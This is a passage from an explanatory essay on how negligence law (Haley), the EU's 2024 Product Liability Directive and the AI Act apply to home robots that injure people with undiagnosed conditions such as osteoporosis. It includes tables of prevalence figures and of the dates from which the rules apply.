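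The makers of the home robot are in much the same position. They can't identify the woman with osteoporosis, but published surveys tell them how many people like her to expect. The table compares Haley's case with three hazards from a robot, using prevalences given earlier:

| Condition | How common | Precaution that covers everyone | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness (*Haley*) | 1 in 500 people in London | A low fence | Very small |
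| Photosensitive epilepsy | 1 in 4,000 people | A lamp limited to three flashes a second | Almost none |
| Pacemaker | 1 in 180 people in the watch study | A gripper without magnets | Some redesign |
| Osteoporosis | 1 in 8 people over 50 | A strict force limit | Movements take twice as long |

Osteoporosis among people over 50 is about 60 times as common as blindness was in *Haley*, so the makers would struggle to call it unforeseeable. They could argue that halving the robot's speed is too great a burden, and a court would have to weigh that burden against the injuries the slower speed would prevent. They would have a much weaker excuse for a flashing lamp because, although photosensitive epilepsy is only an eighth as common as blindness was in *Haley*, the precaution costs almost nothing.

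*Haley* may be more favourable to someone with an undiagnosed condition than it was to Haley himself. The judges expected a blind pedestrian to take reasonable care of himself, as Haley did by using his stick. The woman in the hallway couldn't take special care because she didn't know she needed to.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Anyone injured can claim, so a guest has the same right as the owner. The definition of a product includes software.

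A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the specific needs of the group the product is intended for. They should therefore give fragile bones a lot of weight if the makers market the robot for older people. This is less clear if the makers market it to young professionals whose older mothers visit them.

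According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text of the directive, the test is the safety that the public at large may expect, not what a particular person may expect. So the woman can't win merely by showing that the robot was unsafe for her. But she could argue that the public expects a home robot to be safe around people over 50, one in eight of whom has osteoporosis.

Several other provisions affect people with hidden conditions:

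- **Warnings.** A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line in the manual telling people with osteoporosis to keep away wouldn't protect the maker, nor would a contract that excluded liability.
- **Scientific knowledge.** A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the time. That would be difficult for a hazard as well documented as weak bones.
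- **Evidence.** If the woman presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's record of the force it used. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective, unless the maker can prove otherwise.
- **Time limits.** She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. The right normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to emerge. This could help someone who learns years later that a fall broke a bone in her spine.

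A court can also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A maker might argue that the man with the defibrillator was at fault if he ignored the robot's question about implants. Moura argues that people who choose to share less data shouldn't suffer or be blamed for it. If courts blamed people for not answering, they would make a voluntary question compulsory. Nobody could fairly blame the woman for failing to mention a disease she didn't know she had.

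If the court finds no defect, the directive gives her no compensation, and she bears the loss unless insurance or another law covers it. Many countries compensate people injured by properly made vaccines, because everyone benefits from vaccination but only a few are harmed. A levy on robot sales could fund similar payments, so that people who benefit from faster robots would help pay for the injuries.

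### The AI Act and when the rules apply

The EU's AI Act imposes a specific but modest duty towards vulnerable groups. The risk-management rule in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups", but it sets no limit on force. More usefully, providers must also set measures and thresholds before testing and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a graded scheme, makers could state in advance the lowest sensitivity they would accept.

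These duties no longer apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and removed machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The dates now stand as follows:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| New product liability rules | To products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
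| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent AI duties for machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

Which liability rules apply depends on when the individual robot goes on the market. The old directive from 1985 still covers a robot placed on the market on 8 December 2026, even if the robot injures someone in 2030.

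In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the British government's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects relatively few machinery products to count as high-risk at present, so few may face the new AI duties at first. Machinery counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. Its AI must serve a safety function or endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a category that requires an outside safety assessment. These categories include those where makers can avoid the assessment by following an approved standard.

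Graded protection could help bring a robot under these rules, because software that estimates frailty to prevent injuries has a safety function, unlike software that only makes a robot faster or more convenient. If the robot also falls into a category that requires an outside assessment, its makers would have to consider vulnerable groups, test the software against thresholds set in advance and keep monitoring it after sale. A robot with one fixed force limit for everyone doesn't need this software, but other AI, such as the system that detects people in its path, might still bring it under the rules.
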